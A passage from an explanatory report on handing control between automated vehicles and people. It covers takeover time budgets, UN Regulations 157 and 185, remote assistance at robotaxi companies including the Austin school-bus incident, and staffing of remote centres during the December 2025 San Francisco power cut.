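Liang and colleagues estimated the buffer from ten experiments whose researchers had recommended a time budget. The mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer was 6.00 seconds, so they suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. But in eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so the six-second mean partly reflects which budgets the researchers tried. In a more direct test from 2021, Li, Wang and colleagues compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. Four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the rate they had set in advance.

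The formula is also slightly circular, because a longer budget makes drivers take longer. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 2.98 with seven seconds and 3.47 with eleven, then fell to 3.08 with fifteen. The effect seems to level off, so a carmaker can account for it by predicting takeover time from tests with a similar budget.

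In the roadworks example, a carmaker that wanted to allow for 99% of drivers and add a four-second buffer would need to give the driver 11.5 seconds, or about 380 metres at 120 km/h. If the car can recognise roadworks only from 250 metres away, it can give the driver that long only at 78 km/h or less. The carmaker then has to fit better sensors, obtain warnings from other vehicles or the road operator, lower the car's speed, or make sure the car can stop safely without the driver.

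### When the request comes too early

Huang and Pitts argued in 2022 that when the time budget is very long, drivers may mistake the early takeover request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. A driver who is watching a film and looks up to see an empty road has no obvious reason to take over. In 2018, Wan and Wu compared time budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, because the longest budgets brought no significant further gain in safety.

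Older participants in a 2020 study by Yin and Pan preferred having 45 seconds to take over rather than 15. Liang and colleagues expect outcomes to improve as drivers get more time, reach a peak and then slowly decline, but nobody has yet measured this curve.

Warning the driver before requesting a takeover could help. The car might announce "roadworks in one minute", so that the driver can finish a message and put the phone away, and request the takeover only when the driver has to act. Drivers who could anticipate a request responded faster, which supports this approach, though few studies have tested it.

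### Why simulator times may mislead

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Simulators probably distort takeover times in both directions. Participants know that they cannot be hurt, so they may respond more slowly than they would on a road. But they also know that the experiment is about automated driving, which may make them respond faster, and 92 of the studies had each person drive under several conditions. Drivers take over about one second faster the second time than the first, and a customer may go for months without having to take over.

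Liang and colleagues note that test drivers on public roads responded faster than the 2.72-second mean, but we can't learn much about simulators from the comparison because test drivers differ too much from ordinary participants. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality, but their highest-quality category combined the five real-car studies with 40 that used moving simulators.

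Simulators are more trustworthy for comparing designs than for deciding how many seconds a driver should get. If drivers in a simulator take over a second sooner after an audible request than after a silent one, they will probably also take over sooner on the road, though perhaps by a different amount. To choose the number of seconds, a carmaker needs a surprise test on a closed track, like the one suggested for Level 2 monitoring.

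### What Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. It allows them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Germany approved one such system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in 2021, when the regulation's speed limit was 60 km/h. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

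The regulation requires the request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe handover, and sets these deadlines:

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Gives a visual warning with sound, vibration or both, suspends films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
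| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to bring itself to a stop if the driver has not taken over |

The car may begin stopping at once if there is a severe failure. While stopping, it must switch on its hazard lights, aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and choose the safest stopping place it can reach. A car that drives itself above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there.

Under the worked example's assumptions, about 15% of drivers would not have responded after four seconds, and one in 600 would not have responded after ten. At the ten-second rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each with one handover a day, would have about 170 cars a day beginning to stop on motorways, so how well a car stops matters as much as how well it warns the driver.

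The driver is not guaranteed the full ten seconds. For a planned event, such as reaching the motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. At a steady 120 km/h, the car covers 333 metres in ten seconds and needs another 139 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so it must issue the request at least 472 metres ahead. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, however close that is. The car must still be able to stop without the driver before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, so the driver is not the only protection against a collision.

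The car also has to check throughout the journey that the driver can respond. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. If it hasn't detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, within the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car issues a takeover request.

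If a driver falls asleep just after the car has registered both signs, the car may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 seconds and wait another ten before it begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. This may be acceptable on a clear motorway because the car is still driving itself, but the driver may not be ready to take over if the automation reaches a limit during that time.

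The signs used to judge whether a driver is available are also a poor guide to what the driver is holding. Handheld devices are among the strongest causes of slow takeovers, but the car can only stop a film on its own screen, not one on the driver's phone. Zhang and colleagues recommend prohibiting handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent.

Once the car has issued a request, the automation may switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that the driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive when looking mainly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors. A driver who reaches step 4 and glances up could therefore have full control of the car before understanding the situation. The regulation reduces this risk by allowing the car to gradually reduce its steering support and by requiring emergency braking to stay available. It also forbids the car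 from switching automatically to Level 2 driving, a switch that could cause mode confusion.

### Regulation 185 and the October 2026 proposals

Regulation 185, which the UN forum adopted in June 2026, covers automated driving systems more generally and could enter into force at the end of January 2027. Japan's representative explained that the drafters relied less on fixed tests than on companies' safety management, safety cases and monitoring of vehicles in service, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

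The regulation distinguishes systems that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over when asked, from those that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a security company's account of the parallel global rules, explains that a system that needs a fallback user must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the rules call a "mitigated risk condition".

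Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want more precise rules for switching the automation off. According to summaries by GlobalAutoRegs, their proposals of October 2026 would require the system to

- keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover is complete, and reduce its own control gradually as the driver takes over;
- warn through more than one sense, and escalate if the driver does not re-engage;
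- suspend films and similar activities on the vehicle's own equipment when the handover begins;
- end the handover and move to a minimal risk condition if the driver is not suitably engaged when the time runs out;
- tell the driver promptly that the handover has ended, and why.

If a driver asked to take over but then failed to engage, the system could resume driving instead of stopping. The proposals also state that an advance notice does not start the handover period, so carmakers could warn drivers early.

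The proposals would also change the test for whether a driver is "suitably engaged". The test now includes contact with the steering wheel. Under the proposals, the driver would instead have to be physically in a position to operate the controls, and would also have to respond appropriately to the handover. This would be a better test, because a hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is engaged, but approval authorities would have to agree on what response is appropriate. Steady steering for a few seconds would be stronger evidence than a single turn of the wheel.

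The proposals would also let the system take back full control if the driver is not driving safely. That could rescue a driver who overcorrects, but like shared steering, it is dangerous when the system has failed to detect the hazard the driver is avoiding.

If too little time remains for a handover, the proposals would have the vehicle go straight to a minimal risk condition without asking the driver to take over. The carmaker would have to decide the minimum time a handover needs. In the worked example, with five seconds left, about one driver in 15 would run out of time before making any input, and an average driver would have only 2.3 seconds to steer or brake.

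## Advising driverless vehicles from a remote centre

A driverless (Level 4) vehicle has nobody on board to take over, but it can request help from a person in an operations centre. That person usually gives remote assistance, which is information or advice that the vehicle uses while it keeps driving itself. Some companies also allow a little remote driving, in which the person steers, brakes or accelerates. The difference matters most when the connection fails, because a remotely driven vehicle then has no driver, while one receiving remote assistance is still driving itself and should be able to stop safely without advice.

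In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from the driverless truck company Aurora, cites a 2023 best-practice document from an industry consortium. That document says remote staff may inform or advise, but only the automated driving system determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. The other six companies described much the same division of work, with exceptions at Tesla and Waymo. Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. Only Waymo reported an outside audit of its remote assistance, which the certification company TÜV SÜD carried out in 2025.

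### One request from start to finish

The vehicle starts the exchange. According to Waymo's letter, the software contacts agents when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and agents do not watch vehicles for signs of trouble. Aurora gives the example of an unusual road closure, and May Mobility's vehicles request guidance before doing something outside their pre-approved behaviour. In Tesla's vehicles, passengers can also ask for help.

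A vehicle won't request remote help if its software misinterprets a situation with high confidence. Remote assistance therefore can't replace a test driver who notices the error.

The reasons vehicles request remote help change as their software improves. Motional, a robotaxi company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Motional gave no totals, so this change could reflect fewer requests about obstacles, more requests of other kinds, or both. If other requests had stayed as frequent as before, the total would have fallen by almost 90%.

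Waymo's system passes each request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The information agents receive varies by company. Motional's agents get data from the outside cameras and sensors, some context and the vehicle's proposed plan, but no cabin video or audio. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its agents can see and hear what the driving system detects, and can see its next planned action.

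The agent chooses from a limited set of answers:

- a fact, such as whether a road is closed;
- approval of the vehicle's plan;
- a different path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area;
- at Tesla, a command to move a short distance, unlock the doors, restart a system or change the destination.

The vehicle is then supposed to check the advice against its surroundings. May Mobility's software can reject a suggestion, adjust it or wait, and it blocks commands that have expired. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make room and rejoined the road along a path the agent proposed.

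If no remote agent answers its request, an Aurora truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, while a Motional car stays stopped and the company may send someone to it. Waymo says its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers.

Aurora links each recorded session to the agent's user identity, and May Mobility records its agents' screens. Motional says that paths reviewed by its agents can also become training data. Training on these paths could reduce future requests for help, but an agent's mistake could spread from one vehicle to the whole fleet unless somebody checks the answer first.

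### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms on the driver's side were extended. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider between the two directions, so Texas law required drivers on both sides to stop. The morning was clear and dry, and the speed limit was 35 mph.

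NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs what happened next, partly from video:

1. An empty Waymo Jaguar, coming the other way in the left through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
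4. Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the stopped bus, including the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

The software had correctly stopped the vehicle, but human advice then made its behaviour worse, even though the companies present such advice as an extra layer of safety. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, says the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

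That assurance is more plausible for suggested paths than for answers to factual questions. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the vehicle can detect the cyclist and reject the path. The vehicle has much less to check a factual answer against, because it asks only when its own perception leaves some doubt. The lane beside the bus may well have been empty, in which case a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong, even though the law requires drivers to wait because a child may be about to step into that lane.

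The vehicle failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to the reason for the law, which was that children were boarding a bus. It was under human influence in the narrow sense that its behaviour changed in response to a human answer.

Markey asks in his report whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Neither a missing licence nor a delay is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's centres in the Philippines. The bus's signals were already active when the Waymo stopped, so even an image delayed by a fraction of a second should have shown them.

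The preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No", what was on the agent's screen or how long the answer took. By early September 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause. Two days after the incident, another Waymo passed a school bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is also investigating that case and similar ones. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that federal regulators opened a query in November into whether Waymo's earlier software recall had fixed the wider problem.

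### Asking a better question

"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. An agent could answer "No" because the vehicle in the picture is not a school bus, because its signals are off, or because the signals are not visible. In the third case, the driverless vehicle should wait. The agent also cannot tell from the wording that "No" may send the driverless vehicle past the bus.

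The agent's view could also have been misleading. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent replied, so someone glancing at a screen might have thought the bus's signals were off. There is no evidence yet that this happened, but an interface should account for the possibility.

The more basic problem is using one person's answer to cancel a cautious default. Suppose, for illustration, that when a vehicle stops and asks this question, the signals are active 80% of the time, and that agents answer correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

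(0.8 × 0.02) / [(0.8 × 0.02) + (0.2 × 0.98)] = 7.5%

So an agent who is almost always right would still send the vehicle past a loading bus about once in every 13 times the answer was "No". Requiring a second "No" would reduce this to about once in 500 if the two agents' mistakes were independent. Often they wouldn't be independent, because both agents would be looking at the same poor picture.

Waymo handles collisions in a safer way. When its software detects one, it alerts an agent to confirm it, but the vehicle is supposed to pull over with or without the confirmation. The same principle for school buses would let an agent's answer keep a vehicle waiting but not release it. The vehicle would move only once its own sensors had detected that the arms were folded and the lights off, or that the bus had driven away. If that proved too slow, a company could allow a release under stricter conditions:

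- the agent answers separately whether it is a school bus, whether the lights are off and whether the arms are folded;
- "cannot tell" is one of the answers, and keeps the vehicle waiting;
- the button that releases the vehicle is labelled "drive past";
- the screen shows the last several seconds as well as the live picture, with a close-up of the signals;
- the vehicle stops again if it detects an active signal after setting off.

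With these measures, a passenger may wait another half a minute behind a bus that has finished loading, but that short delay is worth accepting to avoid passing a bus that is still loading.

A company can test such changes without putting a vehicle on the road. Waymo already trains agents with recordings of real events, and Austin's school buses carry outside cameras that can establish whether the signals were on. A useful test would

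1. collect recorded encounters in which the correct answer is known from another camera;
2. include glare, partly hidden buses and other drivers who pass illegally;
3. assign different wordings and screen layouts to agents at random;
4. count mistakes that release the vehicle separately from mistakes that keep it waiting;
5. continue each wrongly released drive in simulation, to find out whether the software catches the error.

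If the current wording led to wrongful releases in 2% of cases and a new one in 0.5%, a company would need about 860 replays with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 15 seconds per replay, that would take about seven hours of agents' time. The company should spread the replays over many agents so that one careless person doesn't determine the result.

Agents also need to feel free to take their time. Waymo measures agents' performance by correctness and handling time, and removes an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake. Motional measures how long agents take to connect and to resolve a request. Companies can reasonably monitor handling time, but rewarding short times will lead agents to answer quickly even when the vehicle is stationary and can safely wait.

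### Milliseconds for the signal, seconds for the person

Markey's report discusses latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent, at length. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement, puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels about 2 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.4 metres in 250.

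| Stage | Time | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Signal one way, American centre | 0.15 seconds | 2.0 metres |
| Signal one way, overseas centre | 0.25 seconds | 3.4 metres |
| Picture out and answer back, overseas centre | 0.5 seconds | 6.7 metres |
| Agent reads the question and answers (assumed) | 5 seconds | 67 metres |

The five seconds are an assumption, because Waymo says only that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that figure is right, moving the agent from the Philippines to Arizona would shorten the exchange from 5.5 seconds to 5.3.

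No improvement in the network would make remote advice fast enough to prevent a collision. A vehicle travelling at 30 mph that starts braking moderately, at 4 m/s², when it sends a request will stop in 3.4 seconds and 22 metres, before the answer arrives. The vehicle should therefore either request advice well in advance or stop before requesting it. Waymo says it does not intend these requests to help avoid collisions, and Motional's vehicles are usually stationary or moving very slowly when they send them.

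Markey's report argues that in a dangerous situation every millisecond counts. This would be a serious objection to remote driving, but it is a weak one to remote assistance, because a vehicle that needed an agent's reply to avoid danger would already be badly designed, wherever the agent was. The report does have a point against Waymo, which plays down physical distance. Light takes roughly 60 milliseconds to travel 12,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so distance probably accounts for about half of the extra delay with overseas agents.

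A remote agent's advice can become outdated within seconds. For example, a school bus might extend its stop arms after the agent has looked but before the vehicle moves. Each answer should therefore include the timestamp of the image it was based on, and the vehicle should discard the answer if it is too old or the scene has changed. The companies told Markey that their vehicles reassess advice before acting on it, but this protects people only from changes that the vehicle can detect.

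### Who may move a stopped vehicle

The seven companies differ in how much direct influence they allow remote staff over a vehicle's movement. The delays in this table are one-way figures the companies gave to Markey's office.

| Company | Most that remote staff may do | Where they work | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
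| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Prompt a stopped vehicle to move at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150, or 250 from abroad |
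| Zoox | Suggest a path | United States | At worst 333 |

Tesla is the only one of the seven that says its staff may drive a vehicle remotely. In its letter, Tesla says they do this only after every other kind of help has failed, to move a vehicle out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The automated driving system has to grant access, and software limits the speed. The letter is inconsistent about when staff can start driving. They can take control at up to 2 mph according to one answer, but only when the vehicle is stationary according to another.

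The speed limit matters because Tesla gave no figure for delay. Markey's report cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a vehicle covers 4 metres at 30 mph and 1.3 metres at 10 mph. The remote driver also needs time to react, so even 10 mph is fast near pedestrians.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a vehicle that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the vehicle to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph, using fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. An agent who makes a car move at a fixed steering angle is doing something close to driving it, even below walking pace.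 Waymo does not say in its letter whether the 2025 audit covered this tool.

Both tools are sensible, but they weaken the claim, which all the companies rely on, that a Level 4 vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without human help. Tesla and Waymo have prepared for vehicles that stop somewhere dangerous and cannot get out of the way. Markey's report similarly objects that the companies assume a vehicle can always pull over without guidance. An assessor should ask how often vehicles stop in a live lane and how long they stay there.

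Agents can also help after a crash, when response time matters less. In January 2026, a Waymo braking from 17 mph hit a pupil who was walking near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

Aurora has no remote controls for steering, brakes or accelerator, so an intruder cannot use them. An intruder could still cause harm through false advice, for example by answering "No" to every question about school buses. Even a system that offers only advice therefore needs to protect agents' identities and the content of their answers. Tesla requires a physical security device to log in, and Waymo restricts each account to the tasks its holder is certified for.

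### Licences, locations and undisclosed numbers

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. In his report, Markey considers this unacceptable because traffic rules differ between countries, and he says no other company has a similar policy. Motional employs a few agents without a licence, but only because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

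Waymo replies that its overseas agents learn American road rules, pass drug tests and have clean driving records. It says that only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. All agents must pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months.

A driving licence is weak evidence that an agent can read a school bus's signals through a camera. Agents who learned to drive where buses have no stop arms need specific training, but the Austin error came from an American centre. Waymo's separate tests are closer to the job, so their results would be much more informative than the agents' licences. None of the seven letters includes an error rate for agents' answers.

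Markey's report also objects that overseas centres may be subject to foreign law instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. This objection concerns who can enforce the rules, so better training would not answer it. A regulator may reasonably want the people who influence vehicles on its roads to be within its jurisdiction.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that companies measure this differently, so the figures would mislead. Nuro cited security and confidentiality. Waymo said that publishing its figures would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and that a raw count of requests is not a good measure because the software answers most of them itself.

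Waymo's last argument is sound but addresses only half of what Markey asked. He also asked what proportion of sessions lead to human input that changes the vehicle's plan, and questions the software resolves itself do not add to that number. The public figures are not enough to work out this proportion. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet driving four million miles a week, or one agent-hour for every 340 miles. If each answer took 30 seconds and agents never paused, they could answer at most one question every 2.8 miles. The real rate could be much lower.

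The companies also disclosed little about mistakes. Markey asked for every crash, near miss or disengagement in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss. Aurora replied that its staff do not operate the trucks, and Zoox pointed to its public crash reports. Waymo declined to provide the information, calling it confidential. Its letter was dated 17 February, five weeks after its agent's wrong answer in Austin and two weeks before the NTSB published its account of the incident.

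Commercial secrecy may justify withholding some of this, such as the exact situations that confuse the software, but it is a poor reason to withhold the number of times an agent's answer led a vehicle to break a traffic law. A regulator could require three figures per million miles, defined the same way for all companies: answers that changed the vehicle's plan, answers later found to be wrong, and wrong answers that the vehicle acted on. Comparing the last two would also show how often the vehicles' checks, which the companies ask the public to trust, catch wrong answers.

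### Rules for remote staff

California controls remote staff partly through its permits. Nuro told Markey that the state's DMV reviews each of Nuro's California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Zoox said its training meets requirements in the state's regulations. Both companies wrote on 3 March 2026, eight weeks before California announced its new rules for driverless vehicles.

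Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. However, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, granted Zoox an exemption that expressly permits it to use remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements. NHTSA could set similar conditions for other companies that need exemptions.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's practices. His office also announced a bill that would set standards for remote agents' location, delay and qualifications, and require companies to report on their use of these agents.

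Other bills deal with remote staff as part of a larger package:

- The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026).
- CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes a provision that would let the Transportation Secretary set further requirements for remote assistants and remote drivers.
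- The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026, would override state laws on automated vehicles, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports. Depending on its final wording, this could affect California's requirements for remote staff.

The executive branch is working on standards for the vehicles themselves. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published on 3 September 2026, the US Department of Transportation promises the first federal safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive. NHTSA also asked for comments on its updated framework for automated vehicles, according to *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) by NACTO, an association of city transport officials. The federal regulatory agenda, on the Office of Management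 and Budget's website, lists a planned rule under which NHTSA would look for objective, repeatable tests of driving behaviour.

Those tests should include the remote agent. A vehicle tested alone on East Oltorf Street might have passed by stopping for the bus, since it would have failed only after someone answered its query. Rules on agents' location and communication delay would not have prevented that failure, because the agent was in Michigan and the vehicle was stationary. A federal test could deliberately send the vehicle a wrong answer and check whether it stays stopped.

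## Staffing a remote centre for ordinary days and emergencies

A driverless vehicle that stops in a traffic lane to request advice may stay there until an agent answers, so how long it holds up the traffic behind it depends on how many agents the company has on duty. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. San Francisco's politicians have pressed the company about this ratio, but the ratio alone can't show whether 70 agents are enough.

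### How many agents an ordinary day takes

The answer depends on four quantities:

- the request rate, which is how many requests arrive per hour;
- the handling time, which is how long each request occupies an agent;
- utilisation, which is the share of agents' time that requests take up;
- the waiting time before an agent starts on a request.

Companies do not publish their request rates, so the rates used here are assumptions. If each of 3,000 vehicles sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the average number of busy agents is

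3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25

With 70 agents on duty, utilisation is 25 / 70, or 36%. Twenty-six agents could handle the average workload, but they would have almost no spare time, so queues would grow quickly when requests bunched together by chance. The following estimates use the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres, which assumes that requests arrive independently of one another.

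| Agents on duty | Utilisation | Chance that a vehicle has to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 23 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 1.5 seconds |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | 0.1 seconds |
| 70 | 36% | Almost none | Almost none |

If each request took 90 seconds, the requests would keep an average of 75 agents busy, so 70 agents could never catch up, even though there would still be one agent for every 43 vehicles. They would also fall behind with 30-second requests if each vehicle sent more than 2.8 an hour.

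The 70 operators Waymo has on duty at any time include a specialist team for collisions and other complex events, and its 3,000 vehicles presumably include some that are parked or charging. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly gives 70 as the number of operators Waymo employs. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The ratio of operators to vehicles may have changed, since Waymo had expanded to 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

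### When a thousand vehicles ask at once

In an emergency, requests stop being independent because one event gives many vehicles the same problem. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each need a minute of an agent's time, and their requests arrive evenly over ten minutes. In those ten minutes, 70 agents can serve 700 vehicles. Serving the other 300 takes another 4.3 minutes. About half of the vehicles wait longer than two minutes.

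This is optimistic because it assumes all 70 agents are free. If 25 of them are busy with ordinary requests, the other 45 serve only 450 vehicles in ten minutes, and the remaining 550 take another 12 minutes.

Stopped vehicles can also cause new requests by blocking others. If every three requests, including the new ones, lead to one more, the original 1,000 become 1,500. Smith warns in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral well beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. He also points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free particular vehicles first.

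Giving each agent several requests at once adds less capacity than it seems to. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided between one and four simulated vehicles through roadworks, with two minutes to deal with all of them. With more vehicles, participants missed more requests and left vehicles standing for longer. Their average workload score rose from 5.5 with one vehicle to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale. They coped best when choosing between paths the software offered, and worst when drawing a path with the mouse. The participants were young and had no experience of the job, so trained agents would probably do better, but the design of the screen affects how many agents a company needs.

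### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent first and wait for it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days later, reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

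The timeline below combines Waymo's account, from its 2026 filing to state regulators, with the city's account, from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some vehicles because its own facilities have lost power |
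| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem vehicles than at any other time |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per vehicle. KQED and a county agency incorrectly reported these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved vehicles 62 times.

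The city recorded 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports. One blocked public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

A shortage of agents may not fully explain the backlog. If each of the 7,000 crossings had required a one-minute answer, they would have kept about 19 agents busy if spread evenly from noon to 6 p.m., and only about 58 if they had all come within two hours. So either the spike was very sharp, the answers took much longer than a minute, few agents were available, or the company distributed the requests badly. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The spike also began at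 about sunset, when a dark signal is harder to recognise, but Waymo hasn't said whether that mattered.

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in questions about dark signals, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes the company's director of product management as saying that vehicles in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. Waymo also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and its system for prioritising problems.

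Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company initially refused to disclose how many vehicles had stalled, calling this a trade secret. Three weeks later it published the number of stops. According to the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, the company had still not disclosed the number of requests, the response times, the number of vehicles stuck at junctions, or the length of the average and longest stops. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether its changes are sufficient.

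### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

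A small team answering only this line would probably have prevented the queue. The 31 calls took up about half of one person's time over five hours. If they had arrived at random, three people would have picked up about 98% of them immediately. A few more people might have been needed because calls cluster in an emergency, and police officers or other cities may have been calling too.

California's DMV requires automated vehicle companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, a duty that state law imposed from 1 July 2026. Emergency officials can declare an area closed to automated vehicles, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it.

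Regulators should measure how long it takes to clear the lane after the first call, as well as how quickly the company answers. On the evening of the power cut, a disabled Waymo vehicle blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Even if Waymo had answered the first call within 30 seconds, the ambulance could still have been stuck until somebody moved the vehicle.

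The two-minute rule has a similar gap. Software can send the order to a whole fleet without an agent, but a vehicle surrounded by traffic cannot carry it out. The order works best when it arrives early enough to keep vehicles out of the area.

### Fireworks and sleeping passengers

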